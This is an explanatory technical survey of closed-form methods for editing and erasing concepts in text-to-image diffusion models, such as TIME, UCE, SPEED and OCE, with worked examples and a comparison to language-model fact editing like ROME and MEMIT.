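# Editing what text-to-image diffusion models predict: methods, tests, and a comparison with language-model editing

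## What it means to edit a text-to-image model

A text-to-image model is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. During training, it learns many associations between words and appearances, such as red with roses, blue with the sky, and a particular face with the Prince of Wales. Some of these associations go out of date, some were wrong from the start, and some concern things the model's owner does not want it to produce. Model editing is a targeted change to a trained model that alters its output for a chosen subject and, ideally, leaves its other output unchanged. It is appealing because it costs less than collecting new data and training again.

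The idea came from work on language models. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, rewrote individual facts in GPT-2 XL. Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023), in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, applied the approach to Stable Diffusion 1.4, one of a family of openly released image models. To their knowledge, nobody had edited a text-to-image model in this sense before. Most of the founding results come from that model and its near relatives. These models are old by the standards of 2026, but how they work still needs explaining because the editing methods depend on the details.

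### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. Its design comes from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021).

The text encoder splits a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns one vector per token. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, this encoder is the text half of CLIP, an image-text model. It works from left to right, so each token's vector can draw on the tokens before it but not on those after it. The vector for "roses" therefore differs between "a pack of roses" and "a pack of blue roses", because in the second prompt it also carries information from "blue". A special end-of-text token comes last, and *ReFACT* (Arad, Orgad and Belinkov, 2023) points out that only this token can gather information from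 the whole prompt.

The image side works on a compressed form of the image rather than on pixels. An autoencoder, a separate network trained beforehand, compresses images into a much smaller grid of numbers and can expand the grid back into an image. Generation starts from a grid of pure noise, which is determined by the random seed, a number that fixes the computer's random draws. The main network takes in the noisy grid, the number of the current step and the text vectors, and returns a noise prediction, its estimate of the noise in the current image given the prompt. A fixed rule uses that estimate to compute a slightly cleaner grid, which goes back into the network for the next step. Rombach's group mentions 25 to 1,000 such passes in earlier diffusion models. After the last pass, the autoencoder expands the grid into a finished picture, probably of red roses.

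The network learns to do this from captioned images. Training adds a known amount of noise to the compressed image and adjusts the weights to shrink the squared error

‖ε − e(z, t, c)‖²

where ε is the added noise, z the noisy grid, t the step, c the text vectors and e the network's prediction.

In Stable Diffusion 1.4 that network is a U-Net, which is mostly convolutional and which shrinks the grid through several resolutions before enlarging it again. The step number and the prompt enter it by different routes. As *Generative Models* (2026) describes the design, the network adds an encoding of the step number inside its residual blocks, whereas the text comes in through cross-attention layers. There, each location in the image has a feature vector x, from which the layer computes a query W_Q x. Each token's vector c gives a key W_K c and a value W_V c. With the queries, keys and values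 stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, and with d the length of a query, the layer returns

output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The layer compares each location's query with every token's key. The softmax turns these comparisons into weights that add up to one, and the output is the weighted average of the token values. Where a flower is forming, the weight on "roses" tends to be high, so the value vector for "roses" shapes what appears there.

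W_K and W_V take only the text vectors as input. These vectors stay the same at every step, so the keys and values don't depend on the seed or the half-finished image. If an editor changes what the matrices return for the "roses" vector, the change affects every step of every picture whose encoded prompt contains that vector. Orgad and colleagues chose to edit these matrices for this reason. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 cross-attention layers, each with its own W_K and W_V.

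### Guidance

One more operation strengthens the effect of the prompt. At each step the model makes two noise predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and classifier-free guidance extrapolates from the prediction without the prompt towards the prediction with it:

guided prediction = e(no prompt) + w[e(prompt) − e(no prompt)]

At w = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at w = 1 the result is the ordinary prediction with the prompt. Above 1, the model also moves away from the unconditional prediction, as *Understanding Diffusion Models* (2022) explains in equivalent notation. The method comes from *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022), which writes it as (1 + w)e(prompt) − w e(no prompt), so a guidance weight of 6 in that paper is a weight of 7 here. A single network can make both predictions because training sometimes replaces the prompt with a blank.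 Ho and Salimans found that stronger guidance improves individual samples but reduces the variety among them.

Guidance multiplies any change an edit makes to the prediction with the prompt, so a small shift in the weights can have a large effect on the picture. The empty prompt passes through the same layers as any other prompt, so an edit can also change e(no prompt). If it does, it will affect every image the model makes, whether or not the prompt mentions roses.

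### The newer architecture

The U-Net is no longer the usual choice. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) still used one, three times larger than before and with a second text encoder. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) replaced it with a diffusion transformer for Stable Diffusion 3. This network cuts the compressed image into small patches, joins the patches and text tokens into one sequence, and runs attention over all of it. Text and image keep separate weight matrices, but information now flows both ways between them. The network also predicts a velocity along a straight line between image and noise. Esser and colleagues show how to rewrite that velocity as a noise prediction, so the terms above still apply.

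*ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) describes diffusion transformers such as Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 as having replaced U-Nets as the state of the art. *DiTailed* (2026) describes the same shift and adds that modern diffusion transformers still take their text vectors from large pretrained encoders.

In a U-Net, the matrices W_K and W_V always receive the text encoder's own output. In a diffusion transformer, Helbling and colleagues explain, each joint layer updates the prompt's vectors and passes the new versions to the next. Those updates mix in information from the image patches, and the step number also rescales the vectors. An editor can still rewrite the key and value matrices for text, but their inputs now depend on the image being generated. This makes it harder to compute an edit from the prompt alone, though experiments are needed to show how much harder.

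### Editing a model, a picture or a prompt

Editing a text-to-image model means changing its weights. If someone edits Stable Diffusion 1.4 to make roses blue, the prompt "roses" gives blue roses to everyone who uses that copy of the model. The prompts "a vase of roses" and "a field of roses" should also give blue roses, while a poppy field should stay red. Without editing the model, a user can reword the prompt to "a pack of blue roses" and will usually get them, but the next user who types only "roses" still gets red ones. Image editing recolours the flowers in an existing picture and also has no effect on the next picture.

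The owner of a hosted service can often get the same result without editing the model, by quietly rewriting users' prompts or filtering the output images. The case for changing the weights is stronger once the weights are public. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, note that Stable Diffusion came with a safety checker that replaces unsafe images with black ones, and that anyone with the code can switch it off. They are also sceptical of relying on cleaner training data alone. Retraining is expensive, and its results are hard to predict, because removing one kind of undesired content can expose another.

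### Four kinds of request

The simplest edit changes a default, such as the colour a model fills in when the prompt doesn't specify one. The editor supplies a source prompt, "a pack of roses", and a destination prompt, "a pack of blue roses". After the edit, the source prompt should produce what the destination prompt already produces. The model can already make blue roses, so the edit only redirects a phrase towards them and doesn't add a new ability.

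An editor may instead want to update a fact. Arad and colleagues change "The President of the United States" from Donald Trump to Joe Biden, and "The Prime Minister of Japan" from Shinzo Abe to Fumio Kishida. Both edits are now out of date too, which is a reason to prefer a method that takes little compute. In this kind of edit, the edited phrase and its new target need not share any words.

Concept erasure is an edit that aims to stop a model from producing a given object, style, person or kind of content. A request to erase a concept doesn't specify what should appear in its place, so the editor has to choose. To erase the style of the artist Kelly McKernan, for example, Gandikota's team make the artist's name behave like the word "art". For nudity, they use an empty prompt as the substitute. Success is also harder to establish than with the roses, because a model that no longer produces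 a concept from its name might still produce it from other wording.

The last kind of request is to rebalance a distribution. Orgad's group found that only 4% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's images for the prompt "A photo of a CEO" showed female figures. The prompt "doctor" also usually produces men, and the editor wants the numbers of men and women to be closer to equal. Checking that balance requires a large set of images, whereas a single image can show whether the roses came out blue. Gandikota and colleagues add that such edits can affect other concepts, so making more of the doctors female may also make more of the teachers female.

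### How fact editing works in language models

Work on language models usually treats a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as ("the Space Needle", "is located in", "Seattle"). A GPT-style language model alternates attention layers, which move information between tokens, with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. A feed-forward layer multiplies a token's vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by another. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed reading such a layer as a memory, in which each key vector responds to a pattern in the input and the matching value vector represents the tokens likely to follow.

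ROME, the method of Meng and colleagues, applies a related reading to the layer's output matrix W taken as a whole. The matrix receives a key k, a vector that encodes the subject, and returns a value v, a vector that encodes properties of that subject. To store a new fact, ROME looks for a matrix that maps the new key exactly to the new value while disturbing the existing pairs as little as possible, in squared error. Bau and others had already posed the same problem for an earlier kind of image generator in 2020. For a feed-forward layer it has an exact solution:

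W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The matrix C summarises the keys that the layer normally receives, and Meng's team estimate it from a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying W_new by k gives Wk + (v − Wk), which is v, as intended. For any other key k′, the output changes by Λ times (C⁻¹k)ᵀk′, which is small when k′ has little in common with k under the weighting that C supplies. The added term is a column vector times a row vector, which makes it a rank-one matrix. This pattern is so distinctive that *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses it to identify the edited layer.

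To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first computes k by running the name through the model after each of several short random texts and averaging the vectors that reach W at the name's last token. It then uses gradient descent to find v, an output vector that makes the model predict "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a". The insertion is a closed-form edit, meaning that a formula gives the new weights with no training loop, but finding v requires a small optimisation.

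The choice of layer came from causal tracing, which involves corrupting the model's input, restoring internal activations one at a time, and checking which ones bring back the right output. In GPT-2 XL, this method pointed to feed-forward layers in the middle of the network, at the last token of the subject. Later users do not always repeat this step. *CounterMoral* (2026), which applies ROME to moral judgments in the same model, takes the layer from a software library's default settings.

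ROME has limits that its inventors state plainly. It inserts one fact at a time, and it works in one direction: "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, took up the problem of scale with a method called MEMIT. It gives up the demand that each new key map exactly to its value, and minimises the total squared error over old and new pairs together. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies this relaxation as the major difference between the two methods, and it is what permits a single formula for a whole batch:

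Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here Δ is the change to the matrix, K₁ has the new keys as its columns, and R holds the errors that the old matrix makes on the new pairs. C₀ has the same role as C above, but is multiplied by a constant that sets how much weight the old memories get.

MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, it edits layers 3 to 8. It starts with the lowest layer and makes part of the remaining change in each one. It recomputes the activations after changing each layer, because the change alters the input to later layers. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave the new answer to 96.7% of the edited prompts, compared with 21.0% when ROME inserted the same facts one after another. However, *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) made MEMIT edits to GPT-J one after another and found that the model's accuracy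 on neighbouring facts declined continuously.

This algebra isn't specific to language, since it needs only a linear map and a way of knowing its inputs. The cross-attention matrices W_K and W_V meet both requirements, so TIME (Orgad et al.) and UCE (Gandikota et al.) can edit them. CLIP's text encoder is a GPT-2-style transformer, so ReFACT can use ROME's formula to insert a key-value pair into one of its feed-forward layers. However, "key" and "value" have different meanings in ROME and cross-attention. In ROME, a key is a matrix's input and a value is its output. In cross-attention, the text vector is the input, and keys and values are the outputs of W_K and W_V respectively.

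### Judging an edit

Papers on editing text-to-image models and language models report the same three measures. For example, one edit that Arad and colleagues test changes "The Prince of Wales" from Prince Charles to Prince William. Efficacy is how often the edit works on the prompt used to make it, so "The Prince of Wales" should now produce a picture of William. Generality, which some papers call generalization, is how often the edit works on related prompts that were not used to make it. "The Prince of Wales in the park" is an easy case, and "Heir apparent to the British throne" is harder because it does not contain the title. Specificity is how often prompts that the edit should not affect stay unaffected. "Prince Harry" should still produce Harry. "Prince Charles" should also still produce Charles, because the edit concerns who holds the title, not what Charles looks like.

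An edit's generality trades off against its specificity. Orgad and colleagues show this with an edit that places cows on a beach. When they let the weights change freely, paintings of cows also appear on the beach, as they should, but so do goats. When they keep the weights closer to their original values, the goats aren't moved to the beach, but the painted cows aren't either. People also have to decide which prompts count as related. In the same group's test set, an edit that turns dogs green should also apply to chihuahuas and bulldogs, but not to wolves. This boundary is sensible, but it is a human judgment that affects the scores.

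The effect of an edit on a single prompt is easier to measure in a language model than in an image model. A language model expresses a fact in a few tokens and assigns a probability to each possible answer. Meng and colleagues count an edit as effective if the new object has become more probable than the old one, which requires no sampling. An image model provides no comparable probability. Its output for "The Prince of Wales in the park" is a whole picture that changes with the seed, so the edit may work in one image and fail in the next. Orgad's group therefore generate 24 images for each prompt and Arad's group 25, and both use CLIP to classify each image as closer to the old description or to the new one. An efficacy of 90% means that CLIP matched 90% of the images to the new description, but CLIP can be wrong about whether the man in the park is William.

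## Closed-form edits of the cross-attention layers

TIME and UCE both treat an edit as a least-squares problem. For each key and value matrix, they find a new matrix that maps certain text vectors to new outputs and changes as little else as possible. Limiting the other changes is the hard part, because the matrix acts on every prompt and the editor can list only some of them. Most of the later variants try to control what happens to prompts that weren't listed.

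### Redirecting a prompt

TIME pairs the vector of each token in the source prompt, "a pack of roses", with the vector of the same token in the destination prompt, "a pack of blue roses". It discards the vector for "blue", which doesn't appear in the source prompt. The edit still includes the colour because the destination prompt's vector for "roses" already encodes it.

Call the source vectors cᵢ and their partners cᵢ′. The old matrix W, which may be W_K or W_V, turns each partner into a target vᵢ = Wcᵢ′. For "roses", this target is what the layer already returns when a user asks for blue ones. Orgad and colleagues then look for the matrix W_new that minimises

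Σᵢ ‖W_new cᵢ − vᵢ‖² + λ‖W_new − W‖²

The sum measures how far the source tokens still are from their targets. The other term penalises every change to the matrix, entry by entry, and the positive number λ sets its weight. Setting the derivative with respect to W_new to zero and collecting terms gives

W_new(λI + Σᵢ cᵢcᵢᵀ) = λW + Σᵢ vᵢcᵢᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying by an inverse then gives the answer:

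W_new = (λW + Σᵢ vᵢcᵢᵀ)(λI + Σᵢ cᵢcᵢᵀ)⁻¹

The inverse exists for any λ above zero, because λI is positive definite and the other terms can't cancel it. Without the penalty, a short prompt would have too few vectors to determine the whole matrix.

The calculation needs only text vectors, and each of the 32 matrices in Stable Diffusion 1.4 can be solved for separately and in parallel. Together the matrices hold 2.2% of the diffusion model's parameters, and the edit takes about 0.4 seconds on one consumer graphics card. TIME also uses versions of both prompts that begin with "A photo of", "An image of" and "A picture of", so four wordings of each contribute to the sums.

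One could also edit only the value matrices. On eight validation edits, Orgad and colleagues got 59.8% generality and 69.4% specificity that way, compared with 67.8% and 65.4% when they edited both keys and values. They chose to edit both because the harmonic mean of the two scores was higher. Eight edits is a small sample, though, and someone who mainly wants to avoid side effects could reasonably edit the values alone.

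### Where the neighbours go

With a single source vector c and target v, TIME's formula simplifies. For any text vector u, the new output is

W_new u = Wu + (v − Wc) × (c·u) / (λ + ‖c‖²)

The edit shifts every output along v − Wc, in proportion to the overlap c·u between the input u and the source c. This is ROME's rank-one update, except that the identity matrix replaces the statistics in C and λ makes the edit slightly incomplete.

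Suppose, for example, that text vectors have only two entries and that the old matrix is the identity, which leaves every vector unchanged. The source is (1, 0), its target is (0, 1), and λ is 0.1. TIME moves the source to about (0.09, 0.91), which is 91% of the way to the target. A neighbouring phrase with the vector (0.8, 0.6) has an overlap of 0.8 with the source, so it receives 0.8/1.1, or 73%, of the full displacement from source to target and moves to about (0.07, 1.33). The vector (0, 1) has no overlap with the source and does not move.

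If the edit is meant to turn dogs green, the neighbour's movement is desirable generality when (0.8, 0.6) is the vector for "puppy", but damage when it is the vector for "cat". The test set that accompanies TIME lists "a puppy" among the prompts that should change and "a cat" among those that should not, but the formula has no input that distinguishes them, and raising λ shrinks both movements.

The formula also shows that λ matters only relative to the squared length of the text vectors. In the validation trial, raising λ from 0.1 to 100 lowered generality only from 67.8% to 62.5%. At 100,000, generality was 33.1% and specificity had risen from 65.4% to 74.5%. Real text vectors are evidently much longer than those in the example, and TIME's usual setting of 0.1 imposes almost no penalty.

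### Listing what should stay

UCE lets the editor name the cats. The editor supplies an edit list of vectors cᵢ with targets vᵢ, as before, and also a preserve list of vectors pⱼ whose outputs should not change. For a concept of several tokens, UCE uses the vector of the last one. Gandikota and colleagues minimise

Σᵢ ‖W_new cᵢ − vᵢ‖² + Σⱼ ‖W_new pⱼ − Wpⱼ‖²

and the same steps (differentiate, set to zero, collect terms, invert) lead to

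W_new = (Σᵢ vᵢcᵢᵀ + W Σⱼ pⱼpⱼᵀ)(Σᵢ cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σⱼ pⱼpⱼᵀ)⁻¹

If the preserve list in the two-dimensional example contains the neighbour (0.8, 0.6), UCE maps the source to (0, 1) and the neighbour to itself, both exactly. The outputs for two independent vectors completely determine a two-by-two matrix, so these two constraints also fix where every other vector goes. Protecting the neighbour therefore moves the unlisted vector (0, 1), which TIME left alone, to about (1.33, −0.33).

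The full method makes a milder edit than this simplified version. The matrix that UCE inverts must have full rank, which requires as many independent vectors as a text vector has entries. Gandikota's team guarantee this by adding the basis directions, vectors with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, to the preserve list. If the example includes them with a weight of 0.1, no requirement is met exactly. The source reaches only (0.19, 0.81), the neighbour moves to (0.66, 0.74), and the unlisted vector moves to (0.84, 0.16).

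TIME is the special case of UCE in which the preserve list contains only the basis directions, each with weight λ. Σⱼ pⱼpⱼᵀ then becomes λI, and UCE's formula becomes TIME's. TIME protects every direction equally, whether or not any phrase lies in that direction.

MEMIT follows by solving for the change to the matrix instead of the matrix itself. Subtracting W from UCE's solution leaves

Δ = Σᵢ (vᵢ − Wcᵢ)cᵢᵀ (Σᵢ cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σⱼ pⱼpⱼᵀ)⁻¹

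This is MEMIT's formula, with the edited text vectors as its keys and Σⱼ pⱼpⱼᵀ as C₀. The difference is that MEMIT estimates C₀ from a broad sample of text, whereas UCE builds it from phrases a person has chosen to protect.

The list of phrases to preserve has to be long. When Gandikota and colleagues erased ten artists, they had to preserve at least 500 others to keep the styles of a hundred artists on neither list close to the original. A long list evidently protects unlisted artists too, presumably because their vectors lie near those of listed ones. Even with a long list, image quality collapses when UCE erases several hundred artists at once.

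### One formula, several targets

UCE uses the same formula for every kind of request and changes only the target v. For an erasure, v is the old output for the substitute, such as "art" or the empty prompt. Rebalancing a profession needs something more delicate, because the editor wants "doctor" to remain a doctor. UCE takes the vector c for the profession, adds attribute vectors a₁, a₂ and so on for words such as "male" and "female", and uses

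v = W(c + α₁a₁ + α₂a₂ + …)

Each α sets how far the target moves towards one attribute. There can be more than two attributes, which matters for race.

TIME uses a cruder method to balance genders. It redirects "a CEO" to "a female CEO" and searches for the λ that makes the edit just weak enough to give equal numbers of men and women. Orgad and colleagues measured bias as the distance from an even split, where 0 is even and 1 means every image shows the same gender. With a separate λ for each profession, average bias in Stable Diffusion 1.4 fell from 0.57 to 0.28. When they edited all the professions together with one λ, it fell only to 0.48. Editing one profession also shifted others with the same stereotype, so making more developers female also made more CEOs female.

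UCE handles this interference with a loop:

1. It generates sample images for each profession on the edit list, and CLIP classifies them by attribute.
2. If a profession's shares are all within five percentage points of the desired ones, UCE moves it from the edit list to the preserve list.
3. For each remaining profession, UCE sets the α values in proportion to the gap between the current and desired shares, and computes the new targets.
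4. It applies the closed-form edit to both matrices and starts again, until the edit list is empty.

(The printed algorithm subtracts the desired share from the current one. With a positive step size, this would push "doctor" further towards men, so the working version presumably subtracts the current share from the desired one.) Each update inside the loop is still a closed-form formula, but the search around it has to generate images, so the full procedure is slower than a closed-form edit alone.

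On 250 images per profession, the average deviation from an even split was 0.67 for unedited Stable Diffusion, 0.44 for TIME and 0.22 for UCE. Adding UCE's preserve list to TIME gave 0.31, so the list accounts for a good part of the gain and the per-profession tuning for the rest. The deviation for "doctor" fell from 0.78 to 0.20, but other professions did less well. For developers it only fell from 0.90 to 0.51, and for counsellors it rose from 0.06 to 0.40. A profession can pass the check in the loop and still drift afterwards, because the preserve list contains only one phrasing of it and preserves that phrasing only approximately.

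Attributes also interfere with each other. Gandikota and colleagues report that 48% of the images generated for "a black person" showed men, compared with 96% for "a native american person". Balancing the images of a profession by race alone can therefore make them more male.

### Updates that cannot reach the preserved vectors

UCE treats preservation as one term among others in its objective. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED*, argue that this is the wrong approach for long lists of edits. They show that the preservation error of the weighted least-squares solution has a positive lower bound, and that these errors accumulate as an editor erases more concepts. Their method, also called SPEED, makes preservation a constraint instead.

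SPEED stacks the preserved vectors as the columns of a matrix C₀. The directions in the space of text vectors that are perpendicular to all of these columns form what Li's team call the null space. To find it, SPEED computes a singular value decomposition of C₀C₀ᵀ, which splits the space into perpendicular directions and gives each a number that measures how far the preserved vectors extend along it. The directions whose number is zero form the null space. SPEED builds the projection Π onto these directions and replaces the update Δ by ΔΠ. Since ΠC₀ is zero, the update leaves every preserved output unchanged, whatever Δ is. SPEED then chooses Δ to bring the erased concepts as close as possible to their targets, with a penalty on the size of the update.

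The idea came from work on language models, where *AlphaEdit* (2024) restricts fact edits in the same way. It transfers easily to diffusion models because the constraint involves only a matrix and its inputs.

In the two-dimensional example, preserving (0.8, 0.6) leaves only the direction (0.6, −0.8) for the edit to use. With a penalty of 0.1, a null-space edit leaves the neighbour exactly in place and moves the source to about (0.22, 0.78). It still wrongly moves the unlisted (0, 1) to about (1.04, −0.04). Preserving one more independent vector would leave only the zero vector in the null space, making any edit impossible.

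The same thing happens gradually in a real model. The dimension of the null space is the length of a text vector minus the rank of C₀, so each new independent phrase on the preserve list removes a degree of freedom. Li and colleagues observe that with a long list, one has to count some directions with small but non-zero values as part of the null space, and then the guarantee no longer holds exactly. Their method, SPEED, therefore refines the list. It first computes an edit that ignores preservation, measures how much this edit would change the output for each phrase on the list, and drops the phrases with a below-average change. It then adds variations of the remaining phrases, perturbing each vector in the directions to which W responds least, so that the variations still mean roughly the same thing. SPEED also keeps the output for the start-of-text token unchanged. Because that token comes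 before all the others, its vector is the same in every prompt, and changing its output would affect every image.

### Turning the outputs instead of adding to them

TIME, UCE and SPEED all add a matrix to the old matrix W. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces OCE, which instead multiplies W by an orthogonal matrix Ω to get ΩW. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them.

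Sun's team motivates this with an experiment on the word "cat" in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Halving the key and value matrices hardly affected the cat. Applying one small rotation to the whole matrix changed what the image showed, and rotating each column separately ruined the image's quality. They conclude that a concept depends on direction rather than length, and that image quality depends on the angles between columns. They call this a toy experiment, and one word is not much evidence for a general claim about how the layers work, so the method has to be judged on its results.

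In its basic form, OCE solves for the Ω that turns the output for each erased concept towards its target and keeps the preserved outputs in place. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has a known solution. OCE multiplies each desired output by the transpose of the current output, sums these products into a matrix M, computes the singular value decomposition M = UΣVᵀ, and sets Ω = UVᵀ.

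An orthogonal matrix can't in general satisfy both lists, because it can't change the overlap between two vectors. In the example, the source and the neighbour overlap by 0.8, but the target and the neighbour overlap by only 0.6. The best compromise sends the source to about (0.14, 0.99), the neighbour to (0.71, 0.71) and the unlisted vector to (0.99, −0.14). All three vectors keep their length of 1, which prevents the stretching seen under TIME and UCE, but the neighbour is less well protected than in a null-space edit.

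To erase several concepts at once, Sun and colleagues turn the whole subspace spanned by those concepts away from directions perpendicular to the targets, and no longer match each concept to its own target. They acknowledge that the results may then fall somewhere between concepts, which makes the method less suitable for redirecting a concept, such as roses to blue roses, than for removing one.

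Their paper also compares the three methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier still recognised the concept in the prompt. Lower is better for erased concepts and higher for the others.

| Test | UCE | SPEED | OCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object erased (mean of five): erased object | 14.0 | 21.8 | 4.6 |
| One object erased: other objects | 98.5 | 98.5 | 98.7 |
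| 10 celebrities erased: erased people | 2.5 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| 10 celebrities erased: other people | 90.9 | 96.5 | 96.9 |
| 100 celebrities erased: erased people | 58.7 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| 100 celebrities erased: other people | 76.8 | 92.7 | 94.4 |

SPEED outperforms UCE only when there are many concepts to erase. With 100 celebrities, UCE fails at both halves of the task and SPEED does well at both. With one object, SPEED is worse on average. For example, after SPEED erased "airplane", CLIP still recognised an airplane in 57.8% of the images, compared with 40.3% for UCE. OCE does better than UCE on every line of the table, though not for every object. UCE is the fastest, taking 2.1 seconds to erase 100 celebrities, compared with 4.3 for OCE and 5.0 for SPEED, but a difference of three seconds is unlikely to affect the choice of method.

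This comparison calls for caution because OCE's inventors ran it and their own method won. They also report that ordinary images stay closer to the original model's after OCE than after UCE, with FIDs of 18.3 and 28.1 respectively when erasing 100 celebrities. But they generated these images from MS-COCO captions, and OCE's preserve list includes statistics of MS-COCO captions, so the FID measures how well OCE protects text it was set to preserve. Without the caption statistics, OCE's FID rose to 22.8, still better than UCE's.

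### Subtracting a concept during generation

*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, July 2026) applies similar algebra to the value vectors themselves. Its method, CARE, changes no weights, so it isn't model editing in the sense used here, and anyone who can run the model without the extra step gets the original model back. It belongs in this comparison because it directly addresses the neighbour problem.

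CARE modifies AdaVD, an earlier method that records the value vector t of an unwanted concept and, during generation, subtracts from each value vector its component along t. A gate applies the subtraction only to vectors that resemble t. The trouble is that t for "Snoopy" also contains whatever Snoopy shares with other cartoon characters. CARE therefore records the value vectors of a few concepts to keep, six by default, as the rows of a matrix B, and subtracts along

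d = (BᵀB/M + γI)⁻¹ t

where M is the number of kept concepts and γ is a positive constant. Directions that the kept concepts use heavily count for less in d. When γ is very large, d points along t and CARE is the same as AdaVD. As γ approaches zero, d approaches the part of t that is perpendicular to all the kept concepts. In that limit Upman and colleagues prove that any value vector made up of kept ones comes through unchanged.

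The proof covers the limit, but in practice the method sets γ to 0.2 or 0.5, because at 0.1 the edit largely preserved the concept it was meant to erase. At that setting, the CLIP score for Bruce Lee was 30.0 after the edit, compared with 30.8 for the unedited model.

Upman's group tested CARE on Stable Diffusion 1.4 against AdaVD and several other methods, but not UCE, so their tests don't show whether it improves on UCE. When they erased Snoopy, his CLIP score fell to 19.4 with CARE and 20.3 with AdaVD, and the FID for images of Mickey Mouse was better with CARE (4.4) than with AdaVD (5.7). But when they erased both characters together, Mickey's CLIP score was 22.6 with CARE and 19.9 with AdaVD, so CARE erased him less thoroughly.

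A result in the paper's appendix weakens the claim that CARE avoids collateral damage. After CARE erased Snoopy, the CLIP score for SpongeBob, whom it was supposed to leave alone, dropped from 27.3 to 22.7, while AdaVD left that score at 27.3. The drop is also hard to reconcile with the low FID reported for SpongeBob.

### What the algebra guarantees

In a U-Net, these weight edits control a matrix's outputs for the listed vectors at every step and for every seed. A null-space edit with a true null space keeps the preserved outputs exactly the same, while TIME, UCE and OCE balance the target outputs for the listed vectors against each other and generally match them approximately.

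The guarantee doesn't extend to other wordings. CLIP's vector for "cat" depends on the words before it, so preserving "a cat" does not preserve "a sleeping cat". Suppose an update Δ satisfies Δp = 0 for the listed vector p, and the new wording has the vector u. The output for u then changes by Δu = Δ(u − p). This change is small if u is close to p or if Δ has little effect in the direction u − p, but the constraint doesn't limit it.

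Erasure has the same gap, and people have more reason to look for it. Sun and colleagues tested nudity erasure with I2P, a collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images without naming the inappropriate content. UCE, SPEED and OCE all reduced sexual content that their edits had not listed, but none eliminated it. The rate at which a detector found sexual content fell from 0.52 in the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 0.24 after UCE, 0.20 after SPEED and 0.11 after OCE.

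A guarantee about the layer's output for one token also does not determine what the picture will look like. The tokens of a prompt share a fixed total of attention weight, so if an edit changes the key for "dog", then "cat" can receive more or less weight in "a dog and a cat" even though its key and value are unchanged. Later layers then process the result nonlinearly, and guidance amplifies the difference.

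An edit can also succeed algebraically but fail in practice because the original model could not draw the target. TIME gives "a dog" the outputs for "a green dog", so if the unedited model draws green dogs poorly, the edited model will too. Orgad and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between how well the unedited model handled an explicit prompt such as "a green dog" and how well TIME worked for the same change.

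Even the guarantee about layers is weaker, or at least less useful, in newer models. Novello and Tonello (2026) report in *Empty SPACE* that closed-form erasure is less effective on SDXL than on the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.5, although both are U-Nets. Their own closed-form method sets 80% to 90% of the cross-attention weights to zero during erasure, and they report that this works better than edits that keep the matrices dense. It also cuts the storage for the modified weights by 70%.

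In the diffusion transformer FLUX.1 dev, Sun and colleagues instead edit certain embedding layers, whose inputs presumably still depend only on the prompt. The body of their paper illustrates the FLUX edits with sample images, such as ones showing that the model can still draw Pikachu and Snoopy after Mickey is erased, but reports scores only for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

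## Edits inside the text encoder

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the prompt affects the picture only through the text vectors. If an edited encoder turns "The Prince of Wales" into vectors like those for "Prince William", the U-Net will draw William without any change to its own weights.

The effect also spreads along the prompt. CLIP's text encoder is a stack of 12 blocks, each with an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. A change at the token "Wales" in a middle block passes through the later attention layers to every token that follows, including "in the park" and the end-of-text token.

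The encoder is also a separate component. Stable Diffusion's developers used a pretrained CLIP encoder and kept it fixed while they trained the U-Net, and FLUX uses the same encoder alongside a second one, T5. Someone who has edited the encoder once can therefore copy it into other generators that use it, including fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion. The edit's effect in another generator depends on how heavily that generator relies on the encoder and whether it can make a picture from the new vectors. A generator that could already draw William when a prompt named him should also be able to draw him from the edited encoder's vectors.

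### Giving the title to Prince William

ReFACT computes a key for the title, searches for a new value, and inserts the pair into one feed-forward layer with ROME's formula. As in ROME, the key is an average of the vectors that enter the layer's second matrix at the subject's last token, here "Wales". ReFACT averages over several prompts that contain the title, such as "The Prince of Wales" and "An image of the Prince of Wales". The vector for "Wales" in these prompts carries information from "The Prince of", so it differs from its vector in "a map of Wales", and the edit can affect the title much more than the country.

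Finding the value required a new method. ROME searches for a value that makes the model predict the right next word, but CLIP's text encoder doesn't output next-word probabilities. It is trained to place each caption's end-of-text vector close to the matching image's vector and far from those of other images, in a space that texts and images share. Arad and colleagues report that ROME's direct optimisation did not work well in this setting, and they replaced it with a comparison between positions in that space.

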